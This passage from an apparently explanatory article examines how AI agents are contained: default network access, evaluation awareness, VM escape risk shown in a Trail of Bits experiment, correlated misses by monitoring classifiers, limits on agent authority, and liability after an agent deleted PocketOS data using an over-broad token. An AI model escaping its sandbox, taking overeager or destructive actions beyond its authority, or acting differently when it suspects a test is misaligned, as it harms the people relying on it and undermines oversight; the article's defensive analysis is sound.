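A product may also ship with its limits switched off. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the same agent listed unrestricted network access as the default, although Microsoft recommended that setting only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. Many customers probably never change the default, so it may matter more than the best protection available.

Strict isolation also makes it harder for AI developers to evaluate their models. Green notes that evaluations work best when a model isn't sure it is being tested, and a completely sealed environment makes the test obvious.

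### Whether one layer can be enough

Anthropic advises companies to use well-tested isolation software rather than build their own. This seems to conflict with a Trail of Bits experiment, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent", partly because even harmless features such as a display give the agent more to attack. But the experiment used GPT-5.6-Cyber, while Anthropic was reporting on its own products in ordinary use. A standard virtual machine may be adequate for an agent that answers customers but not for one that specialises in breaking software.

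Adding a second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two monitoring models each miss 17% of overeager actions, which is about the rate for Anthropic's classifier. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same action only about 3% of the time. But similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the combined rate could stay close to 17%. A network block is a better second layer than another monitoring model because a persuasive message has no effect on the block.

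Even a layer that works perfectly may control only what an agent can reach. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes this from what the agent may do there, and discusses an agent that made calls to a gym's booking system. The agent's authority covered which part of the system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on, and a stronger sandbox would not have added that limit.

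### Who answers for an undeclared effect

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs common rules that are enforced uniformly. Either approach would fit OpenAI's case fairly well, because OpenAI built the models, chose the tasks and ran the environment itself.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties are involved. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer is a mixture of the two. Microsoft says an agent may have less authority than the person who asks it to act, but never more. This prevents a junior employee from using an administrator's rights through a shared agent. Microsoft also wants platforms to record each consequential action, like the call records that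 Surapani and colleagues describe.

Such a record would have made it easier to establish what happened in the PocketOS deletion, but not who was to blame. Anthropic made the model, Cursor supplied the agent, PocketOS left the token in a file, and Railway issued a token that could do more than its purpose suggested. Even if AI companies were liable for their agents, a court would still have to decide whose agent it was and how much of the loss to assign to Railway and PocketOS for issuing and storing the token.
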